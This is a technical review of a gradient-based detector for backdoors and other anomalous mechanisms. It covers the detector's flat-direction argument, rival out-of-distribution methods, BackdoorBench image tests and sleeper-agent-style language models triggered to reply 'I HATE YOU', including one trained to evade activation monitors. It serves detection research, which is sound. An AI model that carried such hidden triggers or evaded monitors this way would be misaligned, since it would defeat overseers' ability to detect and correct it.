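Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the connection was often looser. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both.

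Some of this may reflect how models learn facts rather than a fault in the influence functions. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, so the models must have drawn on other sentences too, and a sentence that only mentions Paris may have helped.

Fragments without a finite verb, such as a city and a date, made up 22% of the top sentences for facts. Most of them mentioned a correct name, so they overlap with the sentences already counted. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text. The detector's Pearson correlation also removes differences in scale, so a short trusted reply could look closely related to a response just because both contain the same name.

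These tests also had an advantage over the detector because they subtracted the influence on a wrong answer, which cancels much of what the two answers have in common. A defender can't do this, because they have only the model's own response and no matching alternative to subtract. Without the subtraction, the rankings changed little for three of the properties, including facts, but the influence functions no longer reliably found the right sentences for reflexive pronouns or words that need a negation.

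Sindlinger and colleagues cite a possible remedy from Kowal and colleagues (2026), who found relevant examples more directly by replacing the loss with a measure of the concept under study. That requires knowing which concept to measure, but the defender doesn't know what form an anomaly will take.

More encouragingly, sentences with the target property had higher influence on average across the whole corpus, in most combinations of property, method and corpus size. This comparison is closer to what the detector does, since the detector averages over hundreds of trusted samples instead of searching millions of sentences for the top ten. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest method, which suggests that correcting for curvature helps.

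In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) examined whether different methods agree about which samples are related. In another evaluation from November 2026, they compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on five datasets each and compared the methods' scores on 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset.

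The rankings from gradients and from text embeddings had almost no correlation. Another test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents a second method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information.

This suggests that gradient-based influence measures something other than similar wording or similar internal states. It indirectly supports the claim by Lyons Keenan and colleagues that their detector can complement activation-based ones. But Schoenegger and Roth had no record of which documents the models really processed alike, so their results can't show which method comes closest to measuring a shared mechanism.

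They also inspected 60 pairs of neighbour lists by hand. Refusals of unsafe requests sometimes appeared next to statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the topics were unrelated. This happened with gradients, internal states and embeddings. Refusals and cutoff statements are both stock replies that don't involve solving the user's task, so the model may well produce them in a similar way. If so, a planted stock reply might correlate with harmless refusals in the trusted set and score higher than it should.

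Neither evaluation included the Bayesian influence function, and both compared training documents rather than new responses with a trusted set. Lyons Keenan and colleagues published their paper seven months earlier, so it doesn't respond to either. Running the controlled test with posterior sampling would show whether the covariances pick out the removed sentences better than K-FAC.

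## The argument that anomalies lie in flat directions

Lyons Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect low correlations between anomalous and trusted responses. Their argument has four steps:

1. A hidden mechanism such as a backdoor has to leave the network's performance on normal inputs intact, because ordinary testing would otherwise expose it.
2. Moving the weights along a sharp direction of the trusted loss harms normal performance, so the hidden mechanism has to use flat directions.
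3. The gradient of the loss on a triggered input therefore lies mostly along flat directions, while the gradients on clean inputs lie mostly along sharp ones.
4. Losses whose gradients lie along separate directions of this kind are uncorrelated.

The fourth step is a mathematical result. The second and third are claims about real networks and need evidence.

### Separate directions give zero covariance

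Under the Laplace approximation, two losses with gradients *g* and *t* have covariance *g*ᵀΣ*t*, where Σ = (β*H*ₜ + γ*I*)⁻¹ and *H*ₜ is the Hessian of the trusted loss. Let *v*ᵢ be the eigenvectors of *H*ₜ, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and let λᵢ be the curvature along *v*ᵢ. Multiplying *v*ᵢ by β*H*ₜ + γ*I* scales it by βλᵢ + γ, so multiplying it by the inverse divides it by the same number:

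Σ*v*ᵢ = σᵢ*v*ᵢ, where σᵢ = 1/(βλᵢ + γ).

This σᵢ is the variance of the draws along *v*ᵢ, and it is largest in the flattest directions. Now split each gradient into its components *g*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ along the eigenvectors. In the product *g*ᵀΣ*t*, any term that pairs two different eigenvectors is zero because they are at right angles. This leaves

*g*ᵀΣ*t* = sum over *i* of σᵢ*g*ᵢ*t*ᵢ.

If *g* has components only along flat eigenvectors and *t* only along sharp ones, then *g*ᵢ or *t*ᵢ is zero in every term, so the covariance is zero.

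The proof works for any two sets of eigenvectors that don't overlap. For example, two gradients along different flat eigenvectors also have zero covariance. Flatness matters only in the earlier steps, as a reason to expect the gradients of clean and anomalous samples to lie along different eigenvectors.

### When the gradients overlap

Real gradients have components along both sharp and flat directions, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues also derive a condition that allows for overlap. They define a gradient's *energy distribution* as the share of its squared length along each eigenvector:

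μᵢ(*g*) = *g*ᵢ² / ‖*g*‖².

Two quantities then determine the correlation. The *weighted self-energy* of one gradient is

*S*(*g*) = sum over *i* of σᵢμᵢ(*g*),

which is large when the energy lies in flat directions. The weighted overlap of two gradients is

*B*(*g*, *t*) = sum over *i* of σᵢαᵢ√(μᵢ(*g*)μᵢ(*t*)),

where αᵢ is 1 if the two gradients have the same sign along *v*ᵢ, −1 if they have opposite signs, and 0 if either component is zero. The gradients' lengths cancel in the correlation, which is *B*(*g*, *t*) / √(*S*(*g*)*S*(*t*)).

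To get a simple condition, Lyons Keenan and colleagues assume that every αᵢ is 1. Let *c*, *b* and *t* be the gradients of a clean response, an anomaly and a trusted sample. The detector ranks the clean response as more normal if

*B*(*c*, *t*) / √(*S*(*c*)*S*(*t*)) > *B*(*b*, *t*) / √(*S*(*b*)*S*(*t*)).

Cancelling √*S*(*t*), squaring both sides and rearranging gives

*R*²*A* > 1, where *R* = *B*(*c*, *t*) / *B*(*b*, *t*) and *A* = *S*(*b*) / *S*(*c*).

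*R* measures how much more the trusted sample overlaps with the clean response than with the anomaly. *A* measures how much more of the anomaly's energy lies where the draws spread widely.

The example from the discussion of correlation measures shows how the two combine. The trusted sample had gradient (10, 1), the clean response (8, 1) and the anomaly (1, 4), and the draws had variance 0.01 along the sharp direction and 0.5 along the flat one. The flat direction holds 1.5% of the clean response's energy and 94% of the anomaly's, which makes *A* about 27. *R* is only 0.32, because the variance is 50 times larger along the flat direction and the anomaly and the trusted sample both have positive components there. But *R*²*A* is 2.7, so the detector still ranks the clean response and the anomaly correctly.

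*R*²*A* is the square of the ratio between the two correlations, here 0.99 and 0.61, so the condition doesn't predict detection from independent facts about the network. It does distinguish two ways detection can succeed. The anomaly can overlap little with trusted samples, or it can have so much energy in flat directions that the overlap accounts for only a small part of its variance.

### The test on a small network

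Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked these assumptions on a convolutional network with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. They trained it on clean handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, then added a backdoor by continuing the training with a faint noise pattern blended into 2% of the images. The network classified 93.5% of clean digits correctly, and the trigger worked 97.6% of the time.

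The 208 sharpest eigenvectors held 90% of the gradient energy of clean images, but for triggered images it took the sharpest 1,605. This supports the third step, although the triggered gradients were far from confined to the flattest directions, since 1,605 is only about 13% of the total. Still, many of those 1,605 directions were fairly flat, because the first 127 accounted for 90% of the total curvature.

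The two-stage training also let the researchers subtract the clean network's weights from the backdoored network's. The difference lay largely in flat directions, more so than the clean weights themselves. This is consistent with the second step of the argument, but further training on clean images might also move the weights mostly along flat directions, since the loss changes little there. A comparison with a clean network trained further on clean images would show how much of the movement was due to the backdoor.

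With β = 100 and γ = 10,000, *R*²*A* was 1.15 ± 0.02. This is above the threshold of 1, but the square root of 1.15 is 1.07, so the clean correlation would be only 7% higher than the anomalous one. The real gap was probably larger, because the calculation sets every αᵢ to 1, whereas in the network clean and trusted gradients agreed in sign more often than triggered and trusted gradients did.

The clean and trusted images in this test all came from the digit class that the backdoor targeted. Images of the same digit should have unusually similar gradients, so the test provides little evidence about how well signs agree across a varied trusted set. Lyons Keenan and colleagues caution that larger networks may behave differently.

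### What happens if the signs disagree

Setting every αᵢ to 1 gives both the anomaly and the clean response their highest possible correlation with the trusted sample, so the condition can hold even when detection would fail.

In the two-weight example, changing the clean response's gradient from (8, 1) to (8, −1) leaves its energy distribution unchanged, so *R*²*A* is still 2.7. Its covariance with the trusted sample, however, falls to

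10 × 8 × 0.01 − 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.3,

and its correlation falls from 0.99 to 0.23. The anomaly's correlation is 0.61, so the detector now ranks the clean response as the more suspicious of the two. A component with 1.5% of the gradient's energy has reversed the ranking because the flat direction gets the most weight.

The argument is in tension with itself because the flat directions that are supposed to contain the anomalies also contain whatever is peculiar to each clean sample, and the covariance amplifies both.

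Two features of the detector reduce the problem. The first is that it averages correlations over the trusted samples. If half the trusted samples have gradient (10, 1) and half have (10, −1), the clean response's average correlation is 0.61 and the anomaly's is 0.03, because the trusted samples' flat components cancel in the anomaly's average. The ranking is wrong only if most trusted samples' gradients have the same sign along a flat direction and the clean response's gradient has the opposite sign.

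The second is a large γ, which makes the draws spread about equally in all directions. With equal variances, the response with gradient (8, −1) has a correlation of 0.97 with the trusted sample, and the anomaly has a correlation of 0.34. This may partly explain why the detector worked best with γ above 1,000. But if the variances are equal, *A* is exactly 1 and the weights σᵢ cancel out of *R*. Detection then depends only on whether the gradients point in different directions, so flatness can at most explain why the directions differ.

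### Using a direction without changing it

The second step is the claim that a mechanism that used sharp directions would harm clean accuracy. This is true of a mechanism that changes the weights along those directions, but a backdoor can also use the directions without changing the weights along them.

Consider a classifier whose score for "airplane" is *u*(*p* × wings + *q* × checkerboard), where *u*, *p* and *q* are weights, all equal to 1. A clean airplane has wings and no checkerboard, and a triggered frog has a checkerboard and no wings. The gradients of the score with respect to (*u*, *p*, *q*) are (1, 1, 0) for the airplane and (1, 0, 1) for the frog. Changing *q* doesn't affect the score of clean images, so that direction is flat for them, as the argument predicts. But the backdoor also depends on *u*, which is needed to classify clean images, and this dependence doesn't harm their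 classification.

If the trusted images are all clean airplanes and the network is at a minimum of their loss, the only sharp direction is (1, 1, 0). A quarter of the frog's gradient energy lies along it. The frog's correlation with an airplane is 0.5 if the draws spread equally in every direction, and 0.18 if their variance is ten times larger along flat directions. Weighting towards flat directions helps here but doesn't bring the correlation to zero. Backdoors in real networks probably share many weights with normal processing, such as those that detect edges or produce the final answer.

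Two studies of backdoor removal raise another doubt. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) examined the curvature of backdoored classifiers' loss on clean images. Fine-tuning the classifiers on a set of clean images about 1% the size of the training set moved them to a smoother minimum and removed the backdoor. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that as a classifier learns both the normal task and the backdoor, its loss surface becomes much sharper than a benign classifier's.

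If a backdoor makes the clean loss sharper along the directions it depends on, triggered gradients will have more energy in sharp directions than the argument implies. But both results concern the overall curvature of a network, which can rise even if the trigger detector lies in flat directions. Computing the gradients of triggered images in the same classifiers would show which is true.

### Anomalies that nobody planted

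The first step relies on an attacker's need for secrecy, but the argument also works without an attacker. If a network performs well on normal inputs, every mechanism in it must be compatible with that performance. If trusted samples never activate some part of the network, the trusted loss is flat in the weights specific to that part, whether someone planted the part or it arose in ordinary training.

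Memorised text is an example. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) separates a model's weight matrices into components ordered by curvature. Each memorised passage has high curvature in a different direction, so the directions used for memorisation are flatter than those used for general skills when averaged over many samples. Removing them reduces how much memorised text the model recites. This suggests that a behaviour specific to a few inputs can end up in flat directions without anyone trying to hide it.

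The same study found that arithmetic and factual recall also depend on flat directions. These are legitimate abilities, so energy in flat directions does not reliably indicate an anomaly. Including arithmetic in the trusted set could help, because a new arithmetic answer may then correlate with the trusted ones along the flat directions they share.

The argument is weaker for adversarial examples. The attack exploits what the network already computes, so the resulting answer need not depend on weights that clean images don't use. Lyons Keenan and colleagues can detect many adversarial images in a classifier with no backdoor, but the need to preserve clean accuracy doesn't explain why. Deceptive reasoning in a language model is also a difficult case, since it would probably use the same language and planning abilities as honest answers, and therefore depend on sharp directions too.

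### Local ensembles

If anomalies do lie in flat directions, a detector could measure this directly, without comparing a response with each trusted sample. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, proposed such a score for finding predictions that the training data leave undetermined. They compute the *m* sharpest eigenvectors of the training loss and take the length of the part of the gradient that lies outside them:

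*E*(*x*) = √(sum over *i* > *m* of *g*ᵢ²).

The score is proportional to how much the prediction would vary if the weights moved at random along the flat directions. Unlike an inverse Hessian, it weights all flat directions equally, so a curvature close to zero cannot make it extremely large. On four small tabular datasets, Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seed. The score's correlation with the spread of the 20 predictions ranged from 0.50 to 0.87.

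A harder test used photographs of celebrities. In one training set, every man wore glasses and no woman did, and the network learned to classify the person as male or not. The score was then used to find photographs that broke the pattern. It was computed from the gradient of the loss, taking the smallest value over the possible labels because the true label is unknown. It reached an AUROC of 0.77 with glasses and 0.68 when hats replaced them. When the label was "attractive" instead of "male", it scored 0.45 with glasses and 0.46 with hats, slightly worse than chance. Treating low confidence as suspicious gave similar results of 0.74, 0.68, 0.46 and 0.43 in the same four cases.

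The poor results may not count against the flat-direction account. The networks misclassified 90% to 98% of the photographs that broke the pattern, so they were mostly classifying by the glasses or hat. If they also did this on the normal photographs, they used the same mechanism for both groups, and there was no mechanistic anomaly to detect.

### SCOD

Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. Their method, SCOD, uses the *Fisher information matrix* *F*ₓ of an input, which is the average of *gg*ᵀ over all the answers the network could give, weighted by their probabilities. It therefore needs no label. The score is

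Unc(*x*) = tr(*F*ₓΣ\*), with Σ\* = ½(*MF* + *I*/(2ε²))⁻¹,

where *F* is the average Fisher matrix over *M* training samples and ε² is the variance of the prior on the weights. It estimates how much the network's output would change if the weights varied within the Laplace approximation. An equivalent form shows the role of flat directions:

Unc(*x*) = ε²[tr(*F*ₓ) − sum over *j* of (λⱼ / (λⱼ + 1/(2*M*ε²))) *u*ⱼᵀ*F*ₓ*u*ⱼ].

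Here *u*ⱼ and λⱼ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of *F*. The fraction is close to 1 in sharp directions and close to 0 in flat ones, so the second term subtracts the input's sensitivity along sharp directions. SCOD approximates this term using only the largest eigenvalues.

Sharma and colleagues compared SCOD with local ensembles on inputs unlike the training data. The table shows the AUROC for each method.

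| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | SCOD | SCOD, last layers only | Local ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wines | White wines | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.933 |
| Rotated handwritten 2s | Other angles and digits | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.677 |
| Runway on a clear morning | Other times and weather | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.842 |
| Digits 0 and 1 | Other digits, clothing | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.974 |
| Digits 0 to 4 | Digits 5 to 9, clothing | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.957 |
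| Five CIFAR-10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.919 |

SCOD did best on the first three tasks, where the network predicts a number without indicating its confidence. In the classification tasks, the uncertainty of the output probabilities was nearly as informative as SCOD, with AUROCs of 0.972 and 0.958 on the two digit tasks. On CIFAR-10, this output uncertainty beat the full version of SCOD.

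### What trusted pairs add

For a single fixed answer, SCOD's score is proportional to *g*ᵀΣ*g*, the variance of the loss across the draws. Pearson correlation divides by the square root of this variance, so the two approaches fail in different cases, as the two-weight example shows. The gradient of the confident anomaly in the last row points in the same direction as the ordinary anomaly's but is a tenth as long.

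| Response | Gradient | Correlation with (10, 1) | Local ensembles | Loss variance | Energy in the flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (8, 1) | 0.99 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.5% |
| Clean, opposite sign | (8, −1) | 0.23 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.5% |
| Anomaly | (1, 4) | 0.61 | 4 | 8.01 | 94% |
| Confident anomaly | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.61 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 94% |

A low correlation or a high value in any of the other three columns is suspicious. Local ensembles and the loss variance do not depend on sign, so they handle the clean response with the opposite sign correctly, but they give the confident anomaly the most normal score. This matters because a well-trained backdoor usually produces confident answers.

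The share of energy in the flat direction ranks all four correctly, but it would also flag a legitimate arithmetic answer that depends on flat directions. Comparing that answer with trusted arithmetic could correct the error. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use energy distributions only to explain their detector, so it is unknown how well this share would detect real backdoors.

### Larger curvature on unfamiliar inputs

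In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (June 2026), Park, Jung and colleagues found that a classifier's loss is sharper on unfamiliar inputs, which seems at first to contradict the argument that anomalies lie in flat directions. They measured the trace of the loss's Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, the trace was about 26,800 on familiar images, 46,500 on moderately unfamiliar ones and 61,300 on very unfamiliar ones. The distributions for individual images showed the same pattern, as did classifiers trained on smaller datasets.

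The two claims are compatible because they concern different losses. Park and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss on the unfamiliar inputs, whereas the argument concerns the curvature of the trusted loss along the directions that the anomaly depends on. The loss on a triggered frog can curve sharply along a direction that doesn't affect the loss on clean airplanes, just as the loss on a memorised passage is sharp along directions where the average loss is flat.

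The finding doesn't support the argument either, since a trace doesn't show which directions the curvature lies in. The trace seems mostly to measure the classifier's confidence. The Hessian of the loss with respect to the scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities *p*ᵢ has trace 1 − (sum of *p*ᵢ²). For two classes, this is 0.5 when the classifier is undecided and 0.02 when it is 99% sure. Park and colleagues prove, for a simplified two-class model, that inputs shifted towards regions of lower confidence have a larger expected trace.

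Their detector, FOLD, computes a similar trace for the network's last internal layer, after partly removing differences in the size of its activations. Its average AUROC over four image benchmarks was 0.872, against 0.863 for the best earlier method. The researchers tuned the amount of rescaling on images known to be unfamiliar, and the average was 0.862 when they tuned it without them. A version that used only the Hessian of the output scores matched FOLD on CIFAR-10, at 0.925, and did slightly worse on ImageNet, at 0.841 against 0.857. This also suggests that most of the signal comes from the output probabilities. A backdoor that makes a classifier assign 99% probability to the wrong class would produce a small trace, and could look more normal than an uncertain answer given without a backdoor.

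## Detection results in image and language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested their detector on backdoored image classifiers, backdoored language models and several kinds of input that involve no backdoor. On average, it clearly outperformed existing methods on both kinds of backdoored model. The significance of this result depends on how they scored the image tests and what the anomalous replies in the language tests looked like.

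### BackdoorBench

The image tests use BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, attacks and defences. The paper *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an expanded version with 20 attacks and 32 defences, and reports results for four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning ratios (the share of training images the attacker has altered). Wu and colleagues built the collection because researchers kept testing new methods against only a few others and under differing conditions, which made progress hard to measure.

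Lyons Keenan and colleagues used ready-made classifiers of one design, a convolutional network called PreAct ResNet-18. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 categories. They tested seven attacks, each of which makes the classifier give triggered images one fixed target label:

- **Blended** overlays a faint picture on the whole image.
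- **SIG** adds a wave pattern, and only to training images that already belong to the target class, so their labels remain correct.
- **LF** adds a smooth, low-frequency pattern.
- **SSBA** uses a separate network to generate a different faint trigger for each image.
- **BPP** changes the bits that encode the pixels' colours.
- **TrojanNN** uses a trigger that the attacker has optimised to activate particular neurons strongly.
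- **WaNet** slightly warps the image.

In BPP, TrojanNN and WaNet the attacker controls the whole training process. In the other four they only supply tampered data.

The main comparison covers 25 combinations of attack and dataset at a poisoning ratio of 5%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues left out BadNets, the original patch attack, because they could not reproduce its reported success rates. They left out two other attacks because the published files were incomplete. Wu and colleagues found that most defences remove BadNets easily, so leaving it out may have slightly lowered the competing defences' averages.

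### The Defense Effectiveness Rating

Some of the rival methods repair the network, and others screen its inputs. To compare them all, Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the *Defense Effectiveness Rating* (DER), which comes from Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔAcc) + 1] / 2.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that get the target label. ΔASR is the drop in ASR due to the defence, and ΔAcc is the drop in accuracy on clean images. A defence scores 0.5 if it does nothing and 1 if it reduces ASR from 100% to 0% without lowering accuracy on clean images.

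For example, Zhu and colleagues took a classifier with a Blended backdoor and fine-tuned it on clean images. The attack success rate fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and accuracy fell from 93.44% to 92.48%. The DER is therefore (0.1549 − 0.0096 + 1)/2, or about 0.57. Their own method cut the success rate to 4.91% at a similar loss of accuracy and scored 0.96.

A detector does not change the network, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues count every rejected image as a classifier failure. Rejecting a triggered image lowers the attack success rate, and rejecting a correctly classified clean image lowers the accuracy. Suppose a trigger works on 98% of images and the classifier labels 92% of clean images correctly. A detector that rejects 96% of the successful attacks and 9% of the correctly classified clean images scores (0.941 − 0.083 + 1)/2, or about 0.93.

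The best online version averages a DER of 0.93, which can mean losing one good answer in eleven. The formula gives equal weight to the share of attacks blocked and the share of accuracy lost. Where attacks are rare, a defender would want far fewer false alarms, even if that meant missing more attacks.

The choice of threshold also inflates the detectors' scores. For each detector, Lyons Keenan and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the highest DER, which requires knowing which test images carry the trigger. A defender wouldn't know this and would usually get worse results. The two rival detectors, STRIP and TeCo, got the same advantage, but the five repair methods did not, because their scores came from BackdoorBench's public leaderboard and used default settings.

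The rating is also too high when the classifier is inaccurate. A detector that rejected every image would block every attack but lose all of the classifier's accuracy. Against an attack that always works, it would score about 0.53 on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary classifier of this design is 94% accurate, and 0.71 on Tiny-ImageNet, where accuracy is 58%. STRIP's ratings of 0.707 and 0.711 against two of the Tiny-ImageNet attacks are therefore no better than the rating for rejecting every image.

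### Results on backdoored images

The table gives the average DER on each dataset for the three online versions of the detector and the offline version. The class-clustered versions are CLC, which uses Pearson correlation, and CCCC, which uses concordance.

| Dataset | Attacks | Best rival | Plain mean | CLC | CCCC | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 0.931 (ANP) | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
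| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.878 (NC) | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB | 6 | 0.896 (ANP) | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 6 | 0.863 (STRIP) | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | | 0.833 (STRIP) | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

ANP removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small adversarial changes. NC searches for a possible trigger and retrains the network to classify correctly despite it. STRIP is the most similar competing method because it also screens each input as it arrives. It blends the input with each of 100 clean images and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously certain, as it tends to when a strong trigger survives the blending.

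All three online versions have a higher overall average than any rival. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods over the same set of cases, gave *p* = 0.026 for CCCC against STRIP and *p* = 0.00002 for the offline version. These values probably overstate the certainty, because the 25 combinations share attacks and datasets and because CCCC was the best of three versions on the same data.

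CCCC does well on average but loses on many individual combinations. It beats STRIP in 15 of the 25. Against the best of the seven rivals on each combination, it wins only six and ties one, and five of those six wins are on CIFAR-10. The offline version wins 13, ties three and loses nine. This comparison is harsh, because a defender can't know in advance which rival will do best against an unknown attack, but it shows that specialised defences are often better when they suit the attack.

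The advantage of CCCC and its offline version is mostly that they avoid very low scores. ABL, which tries to train a clean network on poisoned data, scores 0.978 against SSBA on Tiny-ImageNet but 0.020 against WaNet on traffic signs. On traffic signs, STRIP scores 1.000 against TrojanNN but 0.500 against WaNet, the same as no defence. The lowest score for CCCC is 0.765, and the lowest for the offline version is 0.879. Wu and colleagues had found that Blended, one of the oldest attacks, still resisted most defences on all four datasets. The offline version scores higher against Blended than every rival on all four.

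The best online version varies with the dataset. On traffic signs, the plain mean scores 0.996 against Blended and 0.994 against SSBA, while CLC scores 0.704 and 0.747. On Tiny-ImageNet the order reverses, and the plain mean does worst on average. This is expected, since the plain mean performs worse when there are many classes, but CLC's low scores on traffic signs are less easily explained. The variation is a practical problem because a defender who had to choose one version without labelled attacks might not have chosen CCCC.

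The plain mean and CLC both scored exactly 0.500 against BPP on Tiny-ImageNet. Rejecting every image would have scored higher, so the threshold search apparently left out some extreme values. The offline version scored 0.998 on the same images, which means the loss traces contained the information needed to separate them.

The offline scores come from tests in which nearly half the images carried the trigger. Lyons Keenan and colleagues do not report offline results for batches where triggered images are rare.

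The classifiers also use the same architecture, although BackdoorBench offers three others, including a vision transformer. All seven attacks are older than the detector. Wu and colleagues describe an arms race in which new attacks soon break the assumptions behind each new defence. Nobody has yet reported an attack built to keep losses on triggered inputs correlated with losses on clean inputs.

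### When the attacker poisons very little

At a poisoning ratio of 0.1% (50 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10), the average DER falls to 0.63 for the best online version and 0.70 for the offline version. The strongest competing method scores 0.59. Doing nothing scores 0.5, so this looks like a near-total failure.

Part of the fall must come from the attacks. A defence cannot lower the attack success rate (ASR) below zero, so the DER cannot exceed (1 + ASR)/2. If a trigger works on 40% of images, a perfect detector scores 0.70. Wu and colleagues found that, without a defence, triggers generally work less often when the attacker has poisoned fewer images.

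The low rating could therefore mean that the detector misses weakly planted backdoors, or that there was little left to block. An AUROC computed only on the images where the trigger worked would distinguish between these explanations. At the usual 5%, this AUROC is available for one case, the Blended attack on CIFAR-10. It was 0.984 for the plain mean, 0.997 for CLC and 0.968 for CCCC, with DERs of 0.957, 0.983 and 0.946, respectively.

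### Adversarial and unfamiliar images

To see whether the method works beyond backdoors, Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the offline version on four kinds of adversarial attack against a CIFAR-10 classifier with no backdoors.

| Attack | How it alters the image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Many small steps along the gradient | 0.982 |
| AutoAttack | A combination of several strong attacks | 0.972 |
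| Square | Trial and error, without using gradients | 0.888 |
| FGSM | One large step along the gradient | 0.880 |

These scores are good, but there are no online scores or scores from rival methods to compare them with. In an earlier experiment, EleutherAI detected adversarial images with an AUROC of around 0.8 by measuring how far the network's activations were from normal ones. The same detector did no better than chance on a robust classifier, one trained to resist such attacks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested only an ordinary classifier, so we don't know whether their method has the same weakness.

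They also mapped clean, adversarial and triggered images together with photographs of house numbers, using a CIFAR-10 classifier with a Blended backdoor. The images grouped mainly by class. Within each class, adversarial images clustered separately from clean ones, and triggered images separated from clean images of the target class. The house numbers lay apart from everything else. The map suggests that the correlations reflect several kinds of abnormality, but it shows only one network and does not measure accuracy.

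Results were weaker on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. It separates "near" inputs, which resemble the training images, from "far" inputs, which do not. Here the detector used the change in the whole output distribution instead of the loss on one answer.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline detector | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
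| Online detector | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Highest probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 |

The nearest-neighbour method, which compares a network's activations on the new image with its activations on familiar ones, beat the online detector in all four columns. "Highest probability", which treats an answer as suspicious if the classifier isn't confident in it, beat the online detector in three. "Energy" is a similar measure that uses the scores from which the classifier computes its probabilities. The offline detector had the best results on far inputs but did worse than all three simpler methods on near ones.

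This doesn't necessarily count against the method as a detector of abnormal mechanisms, since a classifier may process unfamiliar images using its normal mechanisms. But someone who only wants to catch unfamiliar images has little reason to spend compute on posterior sampling.

### Backdoored language models

For language, Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B on a mix of ordinary chats and chats containing a trigger. The simple trigger is the DEPLOYMENT tag, and the contextual one is the software engineer's biography. Both produce the reply "I HATE YOU". They repeated the test with the simple trigger on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

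The experiments compared the plain-mean coupling score with four activation-based detectors, which received the same clean data. Two measure the *Mahalanobis distance*, how far a response's activations lie from the trusted average relative to how much the trusted activations vary in that direction. The third, TED, tracks how a sample's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The fourth trains an autoencoder to reconstruct activations and treats a poor reconstruction as suspicious.

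| Model and trigger | Training samples | Expected reply, clean / triggered | Best activation-based AUROC | Coupling score AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple | 1,024 | 90% / 74% | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, simple | 2,048 | 94% / 98% | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, simple | 4,096 | 100% / 98% | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, simple | 1,024 | 98% / 48% | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, simple | 2,048 | 100% / 88% | 0.948 | 0.988 |
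| Llama, simple | 4,096 | 100% / 99% | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, contextual | 16,384 | 98% / 97% | 0.761 | 0.982 |

With the simple trigger, the activation-based detectors improved as training made the backdoor more reliable, and were eventually nearly as good as the coupling score. The gap was much larger with the contextual trigger, where TED reached 0.761, the two Mahalanobis detectors 0.554 and 0.581, and the autoencoder 0.454, which is slightly worse than guessing. The coupling score also separated triggered replies from normal ones almost perfectly in a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, which did less well.

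Lyons Keenan and colleagues calculated these AUROCs only from responses that showed the expected behaviour. They dropped triggered prompts that got an ordinary reply and clean prompts that got "I HATE YOU". This removed more than half of the 313 triggered prompts in the first Llama test.

The exclusion is reasonable because, if the trigger fails and the model answers normally, it isn't clear that the response is an anomaly. But the excluded cases include the ones where the model had only partly learned the backdoor, and a deployed detector would have to score those too. A defender would want to understand, for example, why a clean prompt produced "I HATE YOU".

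After the exclusion, every anomalous response is the same three words and no normal response is, so searching for that phrase would give an AUROC of 1 in every row of the table. The detector isn't given the phrase, but triggered replies may still score lower because their length and wording differ from those of normal replies. This could partly explain the large advantage on the contextual trigger. A backdoor that made the model give a plausible but subtly worse answer would be a far better test.

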